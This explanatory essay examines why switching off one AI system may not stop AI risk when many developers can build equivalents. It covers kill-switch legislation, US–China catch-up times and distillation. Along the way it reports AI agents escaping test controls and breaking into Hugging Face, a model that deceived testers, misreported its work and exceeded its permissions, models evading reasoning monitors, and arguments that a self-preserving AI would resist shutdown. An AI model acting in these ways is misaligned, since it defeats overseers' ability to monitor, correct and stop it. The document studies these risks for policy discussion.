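# Shutting down one AI system versus stopping AI development as a whole

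## What does switching off one AI system leave undone?

Switching off one dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system leaves the danger in place, according to the many-developers argument, because other developers will build similar systems. The argument responds to a debate about AI safety. Some researchers fear that systems more capable than humans will escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone, and a common reply is that people can switch a misbehaving system off.

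### Models, weights and developers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a little code that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of weights until the model starts to talk like a person, as Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). (Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and shaped much of the present form of the many-developers argument.) Training takes compute, or computing work, which engineers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The largest training runs need datacenters full of specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), whose leading supplier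 is Nvidia.

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi compete to build the strongest open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify because the developer publishes the weights.

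Shutting a model down means stopping its running copies or deleting its weights, which are expensive to produce. Even deletion leaves in place the training program, the chips, the published research, the engineers' know-how and the other companies developing AI.

### The objection at full strength

People have discussed an off switch for about as long as they have worried about AI. In a 1951 passage quoted by Wilks (2019), Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, quotes President Trump expressing the idea more loosely, saying that we "always have something to stop them."

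The objection has a better case than either man made for it. A model can act only while it runs on a machine, and every machine has an owner who can cut the power. The owner can also easily delete the weights, which is what the blog post *Just switch it off* takes "switching off" to mean. Developers are also working on noticing trouble early. According to Axios, OpenAI has an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

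One argument is that nobody has to give up AI, because developers can build models, watch them and delete the dangerous ones. This applies to all developers, since each can switch off its own models and would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. Any serious answer has to address this version of the argument.

### Five premises

In an invented example, a company called Alder discovers in March that its newest model has been breaking into other firms' computers. Alder stops every copy and successfully deletes the weights. Its rival, Birch, keeps its chips running, and its engineers have read the same papers. In July Birch finishes an equally capable model with much the same training and faults. Alder's decision has delayed the problem by four months. Birch can shut its model down too, but its staff may not notice the faults or may believe they can fix them. If Birch does delete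 its model, a third company may finish a similar one in the autumn.

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The switch works: a developer that decides to shut down its model succeeds.
2. Other developers can build an equivalent system.
3. They will do so within a short time.
4. Their system will be dangerous too.
5. No person or institution will reliably switch off every such system in time.

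Shutting down one system therefore delays the harm without preventing it. The delay may still be worthwhile if somebody uses the four months for the separate work of making Birch's model safer.

The case for premise 2 is that people still know how to build an AI system after its file is deleted. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* summarizes this as "We can invent but we can't un-invent." Premise 3 depends on catch-up time, which is how long it takes another developer to reach a capability after the first one does.

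The argument depends mostly on Premise 5, because in the strong form of the objection every developer already has an off switch. Suppose ten developers in turn build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 95% chance of shutting its own down in time. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

Real developers may do worse than 95%, because they first have to notice that a model is misbehaving and then be willing to shut it down. Axios reports that, by Anthropic's own account, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped the company's automated monitoring in all ten trials, and the monitoring reliably caught only 8. Those attacks were designed to be hard to spot, so the same monitor would catch a clumsy model more easily. *Just switch it off* lists reasons a leading company might be unwilling to shut a model down: lost profit, bad publicity, market share lost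 to competitors, and a national fear of falling behind in an arms race. Many customers might also object to losing a model they like.

### Two other answers to the objection

People who worry about AI often answer the objection that we could just switch it off by saying that the AI would resist. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a system with a goal of self-preservation would try to avoid shutdown, and might control people or get rid of them to make sure it stayed on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom* why the chimpanzees have not flicked the off switch on humanity. He says that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this better.

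Another common answer is that there are too many copies to find. A strong system runs on many computers, so no single switch turns it off, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

Both answers deny premise 1, but the many-developers argument depends on neither. Alder's model did not resist and left no stray copy behind, and Birch still finished in July. A reader who rejects both answers because scheming machines seem far-fetched therefore still has to address the many-developers argument.

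Bengio distinguishes between the control problem and the coordination problem. The control problem is how to make an AI behave as its developers intend. The coordination problem is how to get many companies and countries, each with its own interests, to avoid building or abusing a dangerous AI. He adds that a perfect solution to coordination would make solving control not strictly necessary, because everyone could decline to run the risky experiments. A perfect off switch would give each developer control over its own model, but it would not reduce the need for coordination.

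### Where the argument comes from

The central argument predates the AI companies. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought people could not prevent it, even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He applied the same reasoning to safety features. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous design.

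Vinge claimed that rivals would continue developing AI despite any ban, but he offered no evidence beyond the incentive of competitive advantage. The five premises of the many-developers argument require only that rivals continue after one developer stops.

Bostrom made the point more carefully in *Existential Risks* (2002), using nanotechnology as his example. He asked whether a ban by most countries on some destructive form of it would make anyone safer if less scrupulous countries "decide to forge ahead regardless". His answer depended on the technology. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough, because a little cheating does only a little damage, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could wipe out humanity. Although Bostrom later became known for warning about AI, he did not apply this argument to it in that paper. He thought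 humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and he recommended developing it early because it could help with the other risks.

The fourth item in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons for pessimism, gives the familiar form of the argument. Yudkowsky writes that humanity cannot just decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human expert at almost any mental task, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He predicts that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the powerful actors all hold back together, he argues, they only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide.

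The next item is about a leader who builds only something weak and safe. Yudkowsky writes that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not prevent Facebook AI Research (Meta's laboratory) from destroying the world six months later. If that laboratory is stopped, "some eager open-source collaborative" may do it a year after that. He concluded that the leader would need a pivotal act, a single action that prevents every other actor from building a catastrophic AI.

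These passages are about a leader who refrains from building a system, while the off-switch objection is about one who builds it and then deletes it. The two cases have much the same effect on everyone else, because rivals keep their chips and staff either way. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how he arrived at two years or five actors, and elsewhere in the same list he gives the gap as six months, one year or three years, so the numbers are best read as illustrations of "soon".

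Yudkowsky's current statement, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), argues for an international ban and against individual acts of violence. He writes that impeding one executive, researcher or company "does not change where AI is heading." He argues that Google would replace Demis Hassabis if he tried to close Google DeepMind, and that if Google's founders closed its AI research altogether, the researchers would go elsewhere. He also gives a reason that the 2022 list did not. Chips are the scarce resource, and Nvidia sells all it can make, so the chips that a ruined company would have bought go to its competitors.

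He contrasts this with opposing coal plants, where each plant stopped means a little less carbon dioxide in the air. Shutting down 5% of AI research, he says, would slightly delay everyone's death rather than reduce deaths by 5%. The comparison depends on the assumption that any one surviving project is enough to kill everyone. If some projects are much more dangerous than others, it matters a good deal which 5% stops.

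### Which premise each critic denies

The most basic disagreement is over premise 4, and anyone who doubts it has little need for an off switch. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer critics who say their company's work will destroy the world. As the title suggests, they do not accept that the catastrophe is coming. A reviewer for Lawfare is milder, calling the extinction thesis unproven because it depends on open questions.

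A critic could also accept that Alder's model was dangerous but argue that Birch is more careful. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky calls OpenAI's management noticeably worse than its peers and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but adds that "None of this makes a difference". That follows if, as he believes, nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, but not if safety mostly depends on being careful.

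An unexpected challenge to premise 2 comes from the website Yudkowsky and Nate Soares run for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its page *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* explains that AI chips are typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than ordinary processors. The supply chain for these chips is so concentrated that stopping new production would need only modest monitoring of a few key suppliers. This seems to conflict with the 2022 remark that GPUs are everywhere, but the two are compatible if premise 2 is limited to the claim that others can build an equivalent system for as long as governments let them get the chips.

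Other critics deny that anyone will go ahead so soon, or at all. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* complains that certain circles take the arrival of AGI for granted. *A frontier AI company should shut down* questions the developers' refrain that someone else will just build it. It argues that governments and competitors would surely take notice if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announced that its product might kill everyone and closed its doors. That is a fair point about a public closure, but the off-switch objection is about a company that quietly deletes one model and starts training the next, which sends no such signal.

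Some opponents of Premise 5 expect governments to recognise the danger themselves. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that states which understood superintelligence as global suicide would have much less reason to build it. Others expect a shock to persuade them. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that a major disaster at one laboratory would restrain the rest, although a sceptic in the discussion thought that even a very late warning "might help a little" and no more.

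Somebody would still need the means to act on many developers at once. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, notes that no infrastructure exists for a government to shut down several companies together in an emergency. In testimony to Canada's parliament, recorded by openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the word "off-switch" for a similar idea, the technical, institutional and legal capacity to make agreements to stop advancing the frontier, and then to verify and enforce them. He told the committee that "we're not there yet."

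## What can be stopped, from one running model up to worldwide development?

Bourgon's "off-switch" would stop frontier development everywhere, whereas the switch in the usual objection stops one model. Several other kinds of stop lie in between, and the table lists eight in all, starting with the narrowest. The times are rough estimates of how long each stop takes once someone has decided on it, excluding the time needed to notice a problem.

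| What stops | Who can order it | How fast | What ends | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A running copy | The developer, or whoever owns the machine | Seconds to minutes | That copy's activity | The weights and every other copy |
| A model in use | Its developer | Hours to days | Customers' or staff's use of the model | Weights, code, staff, methods, chips |
| A model's weights | Whoever holds them | Minutes, or longer if there are backups to find | The ability to run that model | Code, staff, methods, chips, and any copies held elsewhere |
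| A training run | The developer | Minutes | Further improvement of that model | Partly trained weights, code, staff, methods, chips |
| A company's frontier programme | Its board or owners | Days, if the staff accept it | New models from that company | Staff who can move, published methods, chips that others can use |
| All developers in one country | The national government | Unclear, as no government has tried | Frontier development in that country | Foreign developers, and the country's own staff and chips |
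| All developers worldwide | Governments acting together | Months at least | Frontier development wherever governments enforce the halt | Expertise, published methods, existing chips, downloaded weights |
| Research and chip production | Governments, above all those of chip-making countries | Months to years | New methods and new chips | Methods already published and chips already in use |

The quick stops in the upper rows leave in place nearly everything a developer needs to build the next system. The stops in the lower rows remove more of it, but many more people have to agree to them.

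### Stopping one model

Operators can already choose which running copies of a model to stop. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft for controlling AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks on their own. The operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not have to wait for staff.

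Being able to stop a model quickly helps little if nobody has noticed the problem. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been ample time to stop the agents, but the estimate is OpenAI's own and is based on a response system it overhauled after the incident.

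OpenAI then deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack, according to Fortune (2026). This had no effect on GPT-6 Astra, which the company was preparing to release by the start of September. Astra had no part in the attack, and OpenAI described it as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved in the breach.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and that in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet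 the bar". *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that also attributes the decision to a failure to meet safety standards.

OpenAI cancelled a product launch but reportedly kept the base model, the general-purpose network that further training turns into a finished product, to train successors from. On 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) leaves open whether the new model came from the same base. Either way, OpenAI still had the staff, code and chips to produce it.

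GPT-6.2 has a fault that resembles one of GPT-6.1's. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), rates it about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The newsletter writer Zvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, along with another that the model is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases where it matters most. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 may still behave better than the model OpenAI shelved. OpenAI also says it has expanded its monitoring and strengthened the containment around internal training and testing.

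OpenAI took less than two months to replace GPT-6.1 after stopping it, while in the invented example of Alder and Birch, a rival supplied the replacement after four months. This is a mild case, since OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 unfit for customers but never called it a threat to humanity. A company that saw a model as such a threat might well wait longer before replacing it.

### Deleting the weights, and what a government could order

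If OpenAI had deleted all of GPT-6.1's weights, including the base model, it would have had to train the model again to get it back. Deletion would not have worked on an open-weight model. OpenAI acknowledged this when it delayed one, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

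Investigators may also need the weights to find out what went wrong, which is a good reason not to delete them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would require companies to preserve them. A Democratic and a Republican congressman introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, says developers of the most powerful systems would also have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

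Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a bill that would let the secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The secretary could issue an order if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if unintended AI conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by limiting access or computing power. The company would carry out the order, because the bill gives the government no way to shut down a system itself. The company would also have to save the weights and operating records, so it could restart the model even after a complete shutdown.

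The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because the breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to outside users and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour). In late November the bill was still in committee.

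Critics of the bill doubt that the government could act fast enough. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also worries that companies would do only what the rules require for safety. His point about speed has some force, since companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident. But the bill would also require companies to maintain their own working means of shutdown, which they could use without waiting for the government.

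### Stopping a training run or a whole company

A developer can stop a training run within minutes, but engineers regularly save the partly trained weights, so they can resume from the last saved version. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn of 2026 and resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg.

So far, the company has made the decision to stop. OpenAI had also paused work on GPT-6 Astra that August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. The Kill Switch Act would not obviously change this, because a model still in training has no outside users.

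A company's board or owners decide whether to close its whole frontier programme, but their formal authority may not be enough to make the decision hold. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman had his job back within five days.

In *Why can't you just turn it off?*, Roko (2023) used the dispute at OpenAI, which was still going on, to answer the off-switch objection. Roko argues that the directors tried to "turn off" OpenAI's push towards smarter-than-human AI and failed because people care a great deal about money and very little about small changes in the risk of catastrophe. Roko adds that people may not take the danger seriously enough to use the switch early on, and that by the time they do, the AI may be too powerful for the switch to work.

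The post is less convincing about the directors' motives. The board publicly said it removed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it, and it never ordered anyone to stop training models. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what happens when a board tries to close a laboratory for safety. It better supports Yudkowsky's prediction that researchers would go elsewhere if Google closed its AI research. OpenAI's employees could have taken their know-how to a company with its own datacenters, and the board could not have made them stay.

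Nobody knows how much time the staff would have lost in such a move, because they never had to make it. They might have needed months to rebuild their tools, and some would probably have dropped out.

### One country, then all of them

A national government could in principle stop every developer on its territory at once. Whether the American government could do so quickly is unclear. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, leave it as an open question whether a president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the legal powers. They also ask whether the companies' foreign subsidiaries and contractors would get in the way. (Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI. The Barnett who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is a different person.)

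Barnett and Scher do not expect a halt in one country to last, because foreign developers would keep working. They see it as a way to use a lead. If American developers were far enough ahead, the United States could stop first and negotiate while the others were still catching up, and the sacrifice would show them that it was serious. With a small lead or none, it would have to stop at the same time as China.

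At the worldwide level, they distinguish the ability to halt AI development from actually halting it. An "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority, perhaps the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, could use to stop dangerous AI development and deployment everywhere. A "Halt" is the worldwide moratorium, which would last until there was good reason to think work could resume without catastrophe.

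Barnett and Scher accept that there is not enough political will for a Halt today, so they ask governments to build the Off Switch first. Governments could build it without stopping any AI development or agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Barnett and Scher argue that the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. A first version might cover only the United States, and later ones could have separate settings for different kinds of AI work or different lengths of time.

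Barnett and Scher acknowledge that an authority able to stop AI everywhere could abuse that power, and that false alarms would be harmful. They suggest a treaty with the same rules for every country, enforced jointly by many governments, but they don't offer a finished design. Their paper is an agenda of about 400 research questions, and one of the questions they mark as most important is what an Off Switch would look like in detail.

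They divide a Halt into three stages. Acute risk mitigation is the response to an emergency, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. Responders would use the tools in the top rows of the table, but they would have to use them on machines with many owners, possibly in several countries. The world could skip this stage if governments acted before an emergency arose.

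A short-term pause, lasting months to years, would allow time to set up a long-term moratorium, which could last for decades or even centuries. The moratorium would have to cover the whole world and survive changes of government. Some narrow uses of AI, such as in medicine, would continue, and states might allow a single closely watched international project to carry on cautious research.

People who raise the off-switch objection propose only the first of these stages. Barnett and Scher consider that insufficient because they think the field needs years, perhaps decades, to learn how to make very capable systems safe, and dealing with one emergency does not provide that time. Someone who expects developers to find and fix the fault within a few months has much less reason to want the later stages.

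### The research and the chips

Anyone who wanted to break a worldwide halt could still use existing chips, published methods and trained people. Chips are probably the easiest of these to control, because few companies can make them and, as Barnett and Scher note, inspectors can detect and count large collections of them. Ending production would stop the stock from growing, but chips already in datacenters would keep working.

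One proposal would give governments some control over chips after their sale. In 2024, Axios reports, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a chip that would run only with a valid authorization. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated tampering. The countries with access to advanced chips would also have to make sure every new one included the mechanism, which would not restrict chips sold before then.

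Published methods can't be withdrawn, but companies increasingly keep new ones secret for commercial reasons, and a government could help guard those. Barnett and Scher mention possible legal precedents, including the US Invention Secrecy Act and the "born secret" doctrine. They also cite the incentives that former Soviet scientists received not to work on nuclear technology. A government that closed an AI laboratory would probably need a similar scheme, or the researchers could move to another company, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

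## How soon could someone else build an equivalent system?

In the invented example, Birch took four months to match the model Alder had deleted. Real catch-up times range from about three weeks, between two American companies, to fourteen months, for a Chinese model to beat GPT-4. Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese and open-weight developers four to eight months behind, but those developers still had a leader to follow.

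### Two kinds of gap

Companies rarely release models of exactly equal ability, so measuring how long one company takes to match another's model requires a common scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. Published figures are usually backward-looking because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast, but someone deciding whether to shut a model down needs that forecast. The two gaps are equal while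 everyone keeps progressing at the same speed, but a shutdown may change that speed.

### American rivals

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it scores 153.5 on Epoch's index. The table shows how long three rivals took to release a model that scored at least as high, based on Epoch's scores from May 2026.

| Company | Model | Released | Score | Time after Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
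| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | 11 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | 20 weeks |

The times are approximate because the margin of error on each score is several points wide, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are effectively tied. Three weeks is far too short for OpenAI to have built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3 Pro, so it must have been well into developing the model when Google released its own. If Google had deleted Gemini 3 Pro on its release day, another company would already have had a replacement in some form.

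In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has an interest in making his company's sacrifice look large, but the release dates above support his account.

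### Chinese companies and open-weight models

Epoch AI calculated how many months Chinese AI models were behind American ones on each day from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and found when the leading American model had last scored no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was longest early in the period, before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024.

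Matching a particular model can take longer than the average. OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, and by December no Chinese model had passed it. On Epoch's later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in late January 2026, nine months after o3 came out.

Epoch used a looser test for open-weight models, covering January to May 2026. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average gap was four months on this test, and six if the open model's best single estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. The choice of test therefore explains much of the difference between four months for open models and seven for Chinese ones. The two groups are also largely the same models, since nearly all the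 leading Chinese companies publish their weights.

In July 2026, the gap between Chinese and American models seemed like it might close. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with an April assessment by the US government's testing centre, which had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind.

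More demanding tests gave less dramatic results. A joint American and British assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber capability, according to an expert in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. That October, an Epoch study listed on its *Open-weight models* page reported a cyber gap of six to seven months for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the gap had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

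The gap may have begun to widen recently. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that it is up to nine months because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American companies have made their models harder to copy. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

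All of these figures probably understate somewhat how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A plausible reason, according to Epoch, is that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for the public tests.

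### What release dates miss

Researchers date models by public release because outsiders don't know when a company finished one. This shortens the apparent gap whenever the leader holds a model back. Suppose a company called Alder finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while its competitor Birch finishes an equal one in August and releases it immediately. The release dates are four months apart, but Birch finished seven months after Alder.

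ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argued in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out. The article therefore adds about two months to the American lead, though this is its author's personal estimate.

The correction matters most if the dangerous system has not been released to the public, like the OpenAI model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. A foreign company can't copy the answers of a model it has no access to, but an American rival with a similar model wouldn't need to copy them.

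### How followers keep up

The most direct way to gain from a leading developer is to copy its model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends questions to one model and uses the outputs to train another, as Helen Toner (2026) explained to a US Senate committee. The technique is standard, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

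American companies object when competitors copy their models without permission. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September, it was reporting that five Chinese firms had collected over 180 million messages in five months, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

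Distillation lets a follower skip the leader's most expensive work. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A follower can train on the successful attempts directly. The Hindustan Times describes a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model.

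That is one test, and the gains across a broad range of skills are smaller. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company reach nearly the same broad ability with several times less compute. That would not make up for a tenfold shortage. He adds that distilled models may do worse outside the benchmarks their developers aimed for. They also probably need some reinforcement learning of their own to reason well.

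The copy may also be more dangerous than the original. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that a copier can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. If Alder had trained its model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, Birch could copy the coding ability and leave out the refusals. Premise 4, that the rival system will be dangerous too, is therefore easier to defend when the rival copies an existing model.

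Followers also learn from published methods. Ho mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies followed with similar models within months, some using several times less compute. Just knowing that such a model was possible may have helped them decide where to put their effort.

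A company copying a method still has to work out which parts of it matter and do a new training run, for which Ho's illustrative figure is three months. In practice, a company starting from nothing needs at least this long, but one with a comparable model almost finished, like OpenAI in late 2025, has already done most of the work.

Later developers have other advantages. ChinaTalk notes that frontier developers pay a premium for new data sets and for practice environments, in which a model tries tasks and gets automatic feedback. Sellers often offer the same material to others months later at a far lower price. Techniques also spread when researchers change employers or talk at parties, and spies can steal techniques or whole sets of model weights. Ho cautions that some of this helps the leaders too, since they hire from smaller companies and read those companies' papers.

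A developer that is behind can sometimes offer a substitute without training an equivalent model. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Tokyo-based Sakana AI launched a system the same month that switches between publicly available models and, according to the company, matches Mythos. Even if that is true, Sakana depends on American companies other than Anthropic keeping their models online.

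### How much of the chase is copying?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to separate what Chinese companies gain by distillation from what they could do alone. According to ChinaTalk's account of the calculation, the top American companies have about sixteen times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months, or half.

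Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a bit more than three months. Distillation is worth two doublings, so it helps a Chinese company about as much as having four times the chips.

That agrees with Ho's "several times", but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because both estimates rely on the same experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model. The first step is also uncertain. At IFP's rate, a tenfold advantage in compute would be worth about eleven months, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates one to two years.

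According to ChinaTalk, six and a half months probably understates a follower's total gain, since it leaves out cheap data, theft and hearing about new methods. Others think the emphasis on copying is unfair. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that people in Washington took an accusation against three companies and applied it to all of China. By September Anthropic was accusing five companies, but China also trains a large share of the world's best AI researchers, and some of its companies' methods for saving compute are original.

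The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag shows Chinese companies are copying, because if they were innovating independently, they would not stay a few months behind year after year. But Ho guesses that the gap in compute has also stayed about the same size, which would keep the gap in capability steady even if nobody copied anything.

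Better evidence may arrive soon. Anthropic says early signs suggest its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If IFP is right, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year. But limits on renting chips tightened at about the same time, so it will be hard to say which change caused any slowdown.

### When there is nobody left to follow

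The Hindustan Times compares China's companies to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. The comparison helps in thinking about what happens when the leader stops.

If every leading American company stopped development today but left its current models available, Chinese companies would match those models in about six and a half months, on IFP's figures, because they could still learn from the outputs. With only their own compute and methods, they would have taken 13 months to reach that level. Since they would then have no better models to copy, they might stay near that level for roughly half a year before moving beyond it. If the American companies also took their models offline, Chinese companies would have only the outputs they had already collected, and catching up would probably take longer.

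This is a crude calculation, and the pause in the middle could easily be shorter. Chinese companies could use the models they had copied to speed up their own research, and Ho says that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog the leader later. They might also get more chips, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. But pushing the frontier takes many failed experiments, which followers have so far been able to skip. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if China had to push the frontier a long way itself. Whether a slowdown in the United States would lose that lead would depend on how China responded.

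None of this would cause much delay if only one American company stopped. Its American rivals have comparable compute and don't need its outputs, so they would carry on, and Chinese companies would copy them instead. The half-year at the old frontier happens only if all the leaders stop together. These facts therefore support the many-developers argument when one company shuts down a model, but count partly against it when a whole country does.

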